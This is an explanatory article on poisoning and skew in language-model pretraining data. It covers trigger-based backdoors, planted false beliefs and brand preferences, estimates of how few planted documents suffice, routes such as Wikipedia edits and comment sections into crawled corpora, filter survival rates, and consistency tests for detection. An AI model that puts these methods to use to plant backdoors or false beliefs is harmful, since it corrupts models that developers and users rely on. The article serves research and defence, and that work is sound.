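# Poisoned and skewed pretraining data in language models: faulty associations, inconsistent logic, and the difficulty of finding and removing them

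## How a base model learns from its text, and what tampering means

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, adjusting the network until its predictions fit the text. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which can continue a document plausibly but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

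The facts a model can state, the associations it makes and the inferences it tends to draw come mostly from its pretraining corpus. Anyone who can add text to the corpus can therefore influence the model to some degree, and an accidental skew in the corpus tends to produce a similar skew in the model. The damage may be a faulty association, which is a learned link that the facts do not support, such as one between a brand of printer and reliability. It may also be selective logic, where a model applies a rule of inference or a standard in some cases but not in others that differ only in an irrelevant respect. Both can happen without any error in the training because of what the training rewards.

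### Tokens and the training loss

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens called its vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. Five of them have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest model has a vocabulary of 64,256, so it splits the same text into more tokens.

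At each position in a text the model takes the tokens so far and spreads a total probability of 1 over the whole vocabulary. After "The longest river in the world is the", a trained model might put 0.7 on "Nile", 0.2 on "Amazon" and crumbs on everything else. Training compares that spread with the token that really comes next in the document, and sums the result over the text:

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding text)

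If the document continues with "Nile", the loss at that position is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. If the model had given "Nile" a probability of only 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. The training program works out which direction to move each adjustable number in the network to lower the loss, moves each one slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of text. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

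The training loss has no term for truth or logical consistency. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows the lack of consistency with a sentence about drink-driving. Training on "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol" raises the probability of "alcohol" after the words that precede it, but no term in the loss lowers that probability after "When driving, it is safe to drink". A model may well get both right, but only because other text and the way the network generalises happen to connect the two.

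The same paper partly explains why such a narrow signal works so well. A text of n tokens constrains n separate predictions, whereas a logical rule such as "if A is a B and every B is a C, then A is a C" excludes only one of the eight combinations of true and false. Next-token training therefore demands a close match to the text, and a model that matches text with regular errors will reproduce those errors.

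### The stages of training

Developers apply this procedure in successive stages, each with different text. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Its developers then trained it with the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage they call mid-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another open family of models, trained in similar stages on less text. The first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the second used 100 billion, and a third used 50 or 100 billion to increase the length of document the models can handle.

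The word "midtraining" has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Midtraining is one form of continual pretraining, which is any further next-token training of an existing model on new text. A researcher who downloads a published model and trains it on a few thousand extra documents is also doing continual pretraining.

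Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on sample conversations. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and becomes more likely to produce the better one. The K2 Team also used reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in a test environment and a checking program scores the outcome. Training then makes the actions that scored well more likely.

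Text planted in the pretraining corpus affects users of the assistant only if its effect survives post-training. Persistence is how much of a planted behaviour remains after post-training or after further training on clean text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the pretraining stage because companies often check their post-training data by hand, while a web-sized corpus is too big to verify in full.

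Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so many experiments plant their text through continual pretraining instead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models from scratch and, for another set of questions, continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). The shortcut is reasonable, but it can make an attack look more effective than it would be in full pretraining, because the planted text comes late and may make up a far larger share of the new training text than it could of a full corpus.

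### Why a rare phrase is cheap to tilt

Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, 900 times before X and 100 times before Y. Let p be the probability that the model gives to X, and leave the rest to Y. The loss over those 1,000 places is

−900 log p − 100 log(1 − p)

and it is lowest where 900/p equals 100/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. So the loss pulls the prediction towards the shares in the text, 90% and 10%.

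Suppose someone now plants 400 documents, each containing the phrase once, followed by Y. The count for Y rises to 500 out of 1,400, so the best predicted probability of Y rises from 10% to about 36%. With 800 planted documents, X and Y would be equally common. In general, if the original counts are x and y and there are k planted documents, the new share of Y is (y + k)/(x + y + k). The size of the rest of the corpus does not affect this share. If each of the 400 planted documents has 1,000 tokens and the corpus has a trillion, the poison rate (the share of training tokens that come from planted text) is 0.00004%, and Y still reaches 36%.

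Common phrases are harder to poison. If this phrase had occurred a million times in the same proportions, the same 400 documents would have raised Y only from 10% to 10.04%. An attacker therefore does best with an obscure subject or a string of characters that occurs nowhere else.

A neural network does not keep a tally, though, so the sum shows a tendency, not an exact number. On some measures, the network's predictions are still fairly close to a tally's. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 snapshots of models in training. A word's overall frequency, its frequency after the few words before it, and its closeness in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers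 via N-gram Statistics*, built prediction rules from counts of short word sequences. The rules picked the same top token as the model 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

But language models don't learn exactly as a tally would. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) compared simple counting methods with transformers, the usual network design for language models. The counting methods did better on sequences with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities, while transformers did better when the probabilities shared an underlying structure. A tally would also need only one document to learn what follows a string found nowhere else, whereas Souly and colleagues needed about 250.

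A model that learns patterns might favour the truth, since true statements are consistent with one another and most errors are not. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small transformers on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%, measured against every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length, so the model had no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. When the false rule was more frequent than the correct one, the model favoured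 it, in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the examples and in 90% when it made up 80%.

These models are much smaller than commercial ones (the largest had about 3 billion parameters), and Krestnikov makes no claim about production systems. The models did shift toward the correct answer over one of the false rules, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and nobody has yet explained why. Still, planted documents usually repeat the same claim, so they resemble the consistent rule more than random noise, and any mild advantage the truth has over noise may not help against them.

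### Poisoning and skew, backdoors and planted beliefs

Poisoning means deliberately putting text into a corpus to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a printer company might publish dialogues across the web in which its own machines are always the best, hoping that a future model will recommend them. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a security non-profit's list of risks, defines poisoning as manipulating data and lists unverified training data as a separate source of bias.

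Skew is roughly a lopsided corpus that no one arranged in order to change a model. A common example is a corpus made up mostly of English text. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) describes how models trained on such text hold a good deal of knowledge about the world yet often fail to produce it reliably in other languages. Skew and poisoning differ in the purpose of whoever supplied the text. Propaganda written for human readers counts as skew when it ends up in a corpus, while identical propaganda posted for web crawlers to collect counts as poisoning. The training loss is the same for both, and it may be impossible to tell from the model alone which one occurred.

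Among planted behaviours, a backdoor appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In the version that Souly and colleagues used, the model writes normally until a prompt contains the trigger string, and then it produces gibberish. A planted belief is a false claim or preference that shows without any trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that states that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, to anyone who asks. ("Belief" here is shorthand for what the model reliably outputs.)

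A backdoor affects only conversations that contain its trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never set it off. A planted belief can affect anyone who asks about the subject, but an ordinary question can reveal it if someone thinks to ask and knows the right answer.

### Tests that can be run

The basic way to check a model for selective logic is the paired test, in which we ask the same question twice with one irrelevant detail changed and compare the answers. The swap, two-language and irrelevant-detail tests below are paired tests. The negation and transitivity tests are similar, but they use different questions whose answers are logically linked.

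| Test | What to ask | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Which is longer, the Nile or the Yangtze? Which is longer, the Yangtze or the Nile? | Names the same river twice |
| Transitivity | Nile or Amazon? Amazon or Yangtze? Nile or Yangtze? | Having put the Nile over the Amazon and the Amazon over the Yangtze, puts the Nile over the Yangtze |
| Negation | Is the Nile longer than the Yangtze? Is it false that the Nile is longer than the Yangtze? | Gives opposite answers |
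| Two languages | The same question in English and in Chinese | Names the same river |
| Irrelevant detail | The question alone, then the question from someone who mentions being a left-handed baker | Names the same river |

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) score models from 0 to 1 on the swap, negation and transitivity tests. The swap score is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same item in both orders. The negation score is the share of pairs for which negating the question reverses the model's answer. The transitivity score is the share of small groups of items whose comparisons contain no loop, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

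A high transitivity score on groups of three items is weak evidence of consistency. Six of the eight possible patterns of arrows have no loop, so a model that answered by coin toss would pass 75% of the time. With five items, it would pass about 12% of the time. The order of the options can also affect the result. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Llama 4 gave a coherent ranking of moral principles for one set of dilemmas, but not when the two options were swapped.

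Test questions that use negation need careful wording. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, ask each question in five forms, including a double negation, and count the model as consistent only if it gets all five right. Models can fail on some forms for reasons that have little to do with logic. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some of the strongest models scored 60 points or more lower on the wording "does it not follow" than on other negated forms. English speakers often use that phrase when they expect a yes, so the idiom may explain part of the drop.

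Simple agreement is the wrong measure for the two-language test because a model that is wrong in both languages agrees with itself perfectly, as *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) points out. Its score instead measures how many of the claims a model gets right in English it also gets right in the other language. One answer per language is also weak evidence, because a model usually draws its answer at random from its probabilities. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) drew twenty answers for each fact and compared their distributions.

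Tests with irrelevant changes have the same weakness, since weak models can give matching answers that share a mistake. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles names and premises in puzzles about who stands in front of whom, and therefore reports both whether the answers match and whether they are correct.

That weakness matters for planted beliefs. If a model has thoroughly absorbed the planted claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, it will pass most of the consistency tests. It will name the Yangtze whichever river comes first in the question, in both languages and to the left-handed baker, and it will reject the negated claim. Only the transitivity test can expose the error, and only if the attacker left the related facts alone. In that case the model still ranks the Nile above the Amazon and the Amazon above the Yangtze, which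 contradicts the planted claim. Otherwise the tester has to check the answer against an outside source such as an atlas. A faulty association is therefore a leaning that holds up across rewordings and that an outside reference contradicts or fails to support.

Showing that a model applies logic selectively requires comparing its answers across subjects. A model that fails the negation test on every subject is just bad at negation. Its logic is selective if it reverses its answer correctly for other rivers but not for the Yangtze.

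Even models that nobody has tampered with can show that contrast. GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of Gu and Chen's base questions right but only 86.6% of the sets of five. The background rate of failure also varies by model and by test. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors on a set of negation problems. A failure alone therefore does not prove tampering. A clean comparison requires a second model that had the same training minus the suspect text. Experimenters can build one, but outsiders almost never have it.

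## How many planted documents it takes, and whether they reach the training data

Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by the share of the corpus that the attacker controls. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text in their 2024 experiments. If an attacker needs a fixed share, large models are fairly safe because they train on more text. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion parameters would train on about 260 billion tokens. To fill 0.1% of that, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

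In October 2025 Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the number of planted documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their corpora. They found that 250 documents were enough at every size they tried. The evidence is weaker on whether an outsider could get 250 documents into a real corpus.

### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a model from a 2022 study of how best to use a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every run with three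 random seeds, which made 72 models in all.

Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred tokens drawn at random. The team chose gibberish as the planted behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model. A backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests is harder to study at this stage, because a base model will usually continue a harmful text even without a trigger.

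To measure the effect, they had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger added and once without, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

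With 250 planted documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The values in the last column of the table below are approximate because they were read from a chart. The chart was published by Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
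|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400 to 500 |

The poison rate falls by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, but the attack does not get weaker. The smallest model was the last to react and reacted the least. With 500 planted documents, all four model sizes ended up with similar results.

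The backdoor also formed quite suddenly. In the two largest models, perplexity after the trigger stayed low until training had covered about 100 to 125 planted documents, then climbed steeply. This fits the failure of the runs with 100 documents, which may have stopped just short of the threshold. The threshold for these models could be well under 250, but the team didn't test any number between 100 and 250.

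### Why the number matters more than the share

Part of the explanation is that the trigger appears only in the planted documents, so by a simple count, the amount of clean text makes no difference.

In the 13-billion-parameter runs with 250 planted documents, the backdoor formed even though the planted documents were about a billion tokens apart on average. The clean text in between could have undone the effect of each planted document before the next one arrived, because every batch of it adjusted the same parameters, but it can't have undone much.

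Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which might offset the dilution from a larger corpus. When they trained the 600-million-parameter model on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents each time. Model size was constant in these runs, so it can't explain why the larger corpora didn't require more planted documents, and dilution itself seems to have had little effect. But the corpus sizes covered only a fourfold range, and faster learning in large models could matter more over a wider one.

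The team then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, the half-trained open model. They resumed its pretraining with added examples in which the trigger came before 300 tokens of German translation, to teach the model to switch from English to German. This is a more demanding test than gibberish because the model has to keep writing fluently as it switches languages. The team varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack was similarly successful in runs that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

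When the poison arrived during training also made little difference. Souly and colleagues took three snapshots of Pythia, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, the middle, and very near the end, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned examples. All three switched language reliably after four batches.

Four batches hold about 4,100 examples, though, far more than 250. The number 250 therefore applies to one attack under one set of conditions. Souly and colleagues found that a model needs more poisoned examples when they are concentrated in a few batches. They suspect that the attack's success depends partly on how many separate times poisoned examples adjust the model. Training makes one adjustment per batch, however many poisoned examples the batch contains.

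They saw the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave a similar result.

The backdoors were also hard to notice. The poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on seven standard benchmarks. Text without the trigger did not set off the backdoor, except that strings similar to the trigger sometimes did at first. This became rarer as training continued on clean text.

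### Where the finding may not hold

All of these attacks used a trigger that an attacker can make as rare as they like. By the earlier tally, however, the number of documents needed to plant a belief about a well-known subject grows with the number of existing mentions. Souly and colleagues did not test planted beliefs, so their result is no evidence that 250 documents could teach a large model that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

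The behaviours in the pretraining experiments were also simple. Anthropic notes that backdoors that insert flaws into code or get around safety training were harder to plant in earlier work, and that the constant number of planted documents may not hold for them.

No one ran the test at the size of the largest models. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 58 times as many as the largest model in the test. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents would be one every 60 billion tokens. The trend gives some reason to expect that they would still work, but this is an extrapolation.

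These were base models. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through post-training, and they say they have not shown a complete attack from planted text to finished assistant.

### From a web page to a corpus

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, which an outside attacker cannot do. Anthropic argues that access to the corpus was always the main obstacle, more than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

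An attacker could plant text through Wikipedia, which appears in most pretraining corpora. In 2023 Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text. Developers tend to use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in the copy, even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Souly and colleagues estimated that such edits could affect about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

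That share is probably too high for current corpora. It implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of the text, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it accounts for 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts tokens and the second counts documents. For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the share hardly matters, because 6.5% of an encyclopaedia with millions of articles is far more than 250 documents. The difficulty would be making many false edits without volunteers or administrators noticing.

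Graf and colleagues looked instead at public comment sections, which exist on many unrelated sites. They wanted to know how likely a comment on a random web page is to end up in a training corpus. They split this into three probabilities and multiplied them:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first, they examined 181,857 pages from a December 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

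For the second, they took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on live sites. They then ran a standard program that extracts a page's readable text and discards menus and other clutter. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

For the third, they ran the extracted pages through the filters behind Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. Language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the extracted pages passed all three stages.

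The whole product is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.0013 pages, which is roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it within reach of automated commenting.

The filters remove most pages whether or not they contain planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score a whole page, so a short comment passes or fails along with the article above it. Polishing the comment therefore helps an attacker little. When the team had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, the pass rate did not rise significantly.

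### How far to trust the estimate

The figure of 190,000 counts pages picked at random. Only about 6,500 of them would have a comment section, so an attacker would need to post far fewer than 190,000 comments.

A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a separate, larger count, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the inclusion probability to about 0.03% and raises the number of random pages needed to around 820,000. Spam filters and human moderators would raise that number further. The team did not measure the effect of either, since that would have meant posting on real sites, and they acknowledge that sites may have protections that are not visible in a stored page.

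The filters are also a large source of uncertainty. All the survival figures come from one openly documented pipeline, and pipelines vary widely in how much they keep. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a sample of raw Common Crawl pages through three public pipelines, which kept 15.3%, 8.7% and 0.2% of the pages. A commercial developer's private filters could keep a share inside or outside that range.

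The 0.13% and the 250 documents are also somewhat hard to combine because they come from studies of different kinds of text. Souly and colleagues planted long documents that were mostly gibberish, while Graf and colleagues measured the survival of short, fluent comments. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of 37 words would install a backdoor, or that gibberish would survive the filters as often as ordinary prose. Graf and colleagues did train models that shifted towards planted preferences, but they set the poison rate directly and did not start from comments that had survived a crawl.

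Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. This comparison makes the attack look more powerful than it is, because an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13%, and each affected page would still be mostly someone else's article. The estimate supports the more modest claim that comment sections are a plausible way to get hundreds of short planted texts into a corpus, provided that the sites let them through.

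### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying adverts on other people's pages, which anyone can do, does not work as a way to plant text in training data. Most online adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl stores the page before that happens. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advert. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame that text extraction does not read. A few slots left readable text on the page, but it consisted of automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

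Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, which disrupts backdoors much more than planted beliefs. Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed the filters, added several kinds of poison, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The random characters of a gibberish attack survived in only 1.2% of the documents. For a backdoor meant to make the model give harmful answers, the trigger string survived in 6.7%, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Planted claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

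This makes sense, since paraphrasing should remove odd strings and keep the meaning. It would probably also keep a false claim written in ordinary English, and may even make the claim more readable. Rewriting could therefore be a decent defence against the attack Souly and colleagues studied, but a much weaker one against planted beliefs. The evidence comes from only one rewriting model given one instruction, and a developer could also ask the model to check facts as it rewrites.

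### Poison Fountain

Some people are already openly trying to poison training data. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to pass faulty text and code to the crawlers that collect pages for AI companies. The aim stated on its website is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The claim that its members work for major American AI companies rests on a source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site.

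Zhang, Jiang and colleagues have made the most detailed measurement of the project so far. They date its release to December 2025 and describe a single web service that writes new material for every request. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses, and three annotators checked 322 of them by hand and found at least one defect in 68%. One sports report named a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. One piece of code had its two branches swapped, so it wrote a blank when it had a value to record. Broken logic was the most common defect in text, appearing in 62.7% of documents. In code it appeared in 56.7%, slightly less often than wrong use of existing software functions (57.9%).

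The team searched Common Crawl's editions from January to June 2026 to see whether any of this had reached the archive that model developers use. They found 14 Poison Fountain documents, ten of code and four of text, all captured from the developer's own address. They also looked up one independent site that had deployed the service and found no record of it. By comparison, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted roughly 40,000 English-language items from the pro-Russian Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

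Filters would not necessarily stop the material if more of it arrived. A public pipeline for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. That pipeline collects code from shared repositories, not web pages, so the figure applies only if somebody uploads the poisoned code to one. Text pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the poisoned text. Even the strict filters were not catching errors. One pipeline kept 13% of the poisoned text but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, which suggests that it was filtering pages by style.

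Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can inspect the data afterwards. That advantage depends on recognising the faulty text. The human annotators in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly on which documents were defective (0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Six language models given the same criteria agreed with the humans much less, scoring 0.16 to 0.57. Human checking is therefore reliable, but a web-sized corpus is too large to check by hand.

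The 14 documents cannot be counted as progress towards the threshold of 250. The 250 laboratory documents all linked the same trigger to the same response, while Poison Fountain produces many unrelated errors with no common trigger. In Krestnikov's experiments with small models, random errors did less harm than a single false rule repeated consistently, and most of the Fountain's output probably resembles the random kind. If its generator makes certain mistakes more often, such as swapping branches, a model might learn those. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the output, and the project's effect on any model is unknown.

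### Whether any deployed model carries deliberate poison

None of these studies shows that a deployed model was deliberately poisoned through its pretraining data. The closest case is a single page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The page's timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. Text from an anti-AI tool has therefore reached a dataset that developers can download and train on. But Nepenthes is mainly meant to waste crawlers' time, and one page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is unlikely to change a model noticeably.

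In a widely shared story from February 2026, quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a writer published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Pretraining takes far longer than that, so despite Schneier's title, the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through live web search. This is a real weakness, but removing the page fixes it, whereas a belief learned in pretraining stays in the model.

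Proving that planted text has affected a model would be hard. An investigator would have to find the text in the model's corpus, show that the model behaves accordingly, and compare it with a model trained without the text. Commercial developers rarely publish their corpora, and they publish no record of what their crawlers collect. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Poison Fountain would be difficult to trace even in an open corpus, because it generates new text for each request and so leaves no known text to search for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could establish its presence in Common Crawl only from the record of which addresses the crawler had visited.

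## Planted preferences and false comparisons

Researchers can measure the effect of a planted claim by training one model with it and one without. Zhang and colleagues did this with false facts and product preferences, and the effect was still measurable after post-training. Graf and colleagues later tried a similar attack on smaller models and found that fine-tuning removed most of the effect.

### A hundred planted comparisons

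Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from the Dolma corpus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the planted text came to 100 million tokens.

The team drew up 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that differ in a checkable way. They chose the favoured product in each pair at random, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For the factual comparisons, they always planted the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant, or Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. Both kinds count as faulty associations, because the planted text gives no evidence for the product claims and the factual claims are false.

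For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that agreed with the planted claim and one that reversed it. The team used 40 of the questions for training, with the planted answers. One question was whether Citroen or Renault has better roadside assistance programmes, and the planted answer was Citroen. The team kept the other ten questions for testing, so a model could not succeed just by repeating a memorised dialogue.

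The planted dialogues used the chat formats of five existing assistants. The team left out the format it later used in post-training because a real attacker would not know it.

To score a model, the team gave it a held-out question and computed the probability of each of the two prepared answers. The attack succeeded if the planted answer was more probable. This measure is fairly crude. If the planted answer's share of the two probabilities rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a failure becomes a success, but a rise from 0.10 to 0.45 still counts as a failure. The measure also doesn't show what the model would write if it answered freely. Comparing the model with a clean one of the same size does at least account for any brands it would have favoured anyway.

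The team post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe conversations, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, on the same datasets. The poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers more than the clean models did, for both products and facts. The attack worked at every model size but changed only a minority of comparisons. The paper charts the increases without giving exact values, on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points. The team saw no clear relation between model size and the strength of this attack, and suggests that incomplete training may be the reason.

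The paper calls an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, which is a low bar. It did not measure the planted preferences in the base models, so readers cannot tell how much of the effect post-training removed.

The paper prints one answer from the 7-billion-parameter base model, to a question about whether Epson printers suit high-volume printing better than HP printers. The answer described Epson's printers as capable but favored HP for its wider range, paper handling and ink management. The planted answers printed in the paper are single sentences that give no reasons. If the HP dialogues were similar, the model generated its own reasons for the preference, which would make its answer more persuasive to a customer than the planted text.

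Each planted claim was probably backed by some 20,000 dialogues, far more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. This estimate starts from the 105 saved models that Zhang and colleagues planned to release, which cover seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. The gibberish attack at four poison rates accounts for four of the settings and two other backdoors account for two more, which leaves one for the planted beliefs. Each model in that setting was therefore probably trained on all 100 pairs. Each pair would then have had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, at around 50 tokens per dialogue. Zhang and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, so we can't tell from their results how few dialogues would have been enough.

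### Texas and California

One planted claim was that California is larger than Texas. After both stages of post-training, the team asked the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model whether Texas has the greater area. It answered no, called Texas "slightly less than California in area", and gave a figure for each state.

| | Area given by the model (square miles) | True area, including water (square miles) |
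|---|---|---|
| Texas | 121,500 | about 268,600 |
| California | 126,500 | about 163,700 |
| Larger state | California, by 4% | Texas, by 64% |

The model gave areas of 121,500 for Texas and 126,500 for California. These figures fit the planted claim that California is larger, but both are wrong: the Texas figure is too low by more than half, and the California figure by about a quarter. The paper does not print the training dialogues for this pair. If they were as short as the printed ones, they contained no areas, and the model generated numbers to fit its answer.

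A reader who checked only whether the answer was internally consistent would find nothing wrong with the areas. Looking them up in an atlas would quickly show whether they were correct, but exact figures can make people less inclined to check.

The model then added that Texas has the higher population density, which is also false, since California has more than twice as many people per square mile. The claim is inconsistent even with the areas the model invented. With 2020 census populations of about 39.5 million for California and 29.1 million for Texas, those areas would give roughly 310 people per square mile in California and 240 in Texas.

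The poisoning may not explain every error in this answer. The models trained for only 5% of the length of a full run, and the clean 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained original. A model that weak makes many mistakes even without poisoning. The paper does not include the clean model's answer to the same question, so the density claim, and perhaps the figures too, could be ordinary errors. The evidence that poisoning changed the models comes from the scores over many held-out questions, and the Texas answer only illustrates what the change can look like.

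### What the swap and transitivity tests would add

Zhang and colleagues did not run the swap test or the transitivity test. Their scoring swaps the two names in the answers but keeps the question the same, so it measures which answer the model prefers, not whether that preference holds when the question changes.

For the swap test, we would ask the model whether California's area is greater than that of Texas. If it has absorbed the planted claim, it will answer yes, which is wrong but consistent with its first answer. If it has only learned to answer no to questions about these two states, it will answer no again and contradict its first answer. The team's held-out questions vary in which name comes first, so such a simple habit is unlikely to explain the overall results. But the team did not pair the two orders of each comparison and report how often a model's answers were consistent.

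A model can also fail the swap test because one name is more common than the other. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, describes a study of statements that must hold in both directions, such as one town bordering another. The models were more likely to accept a statement when the more common name came first. The researchers traced part of this bias to the pretraining data. The gap largely disappeared when both names were common, so a failure on Texas and California would be somewhat more suspicious than a failure on two villages.

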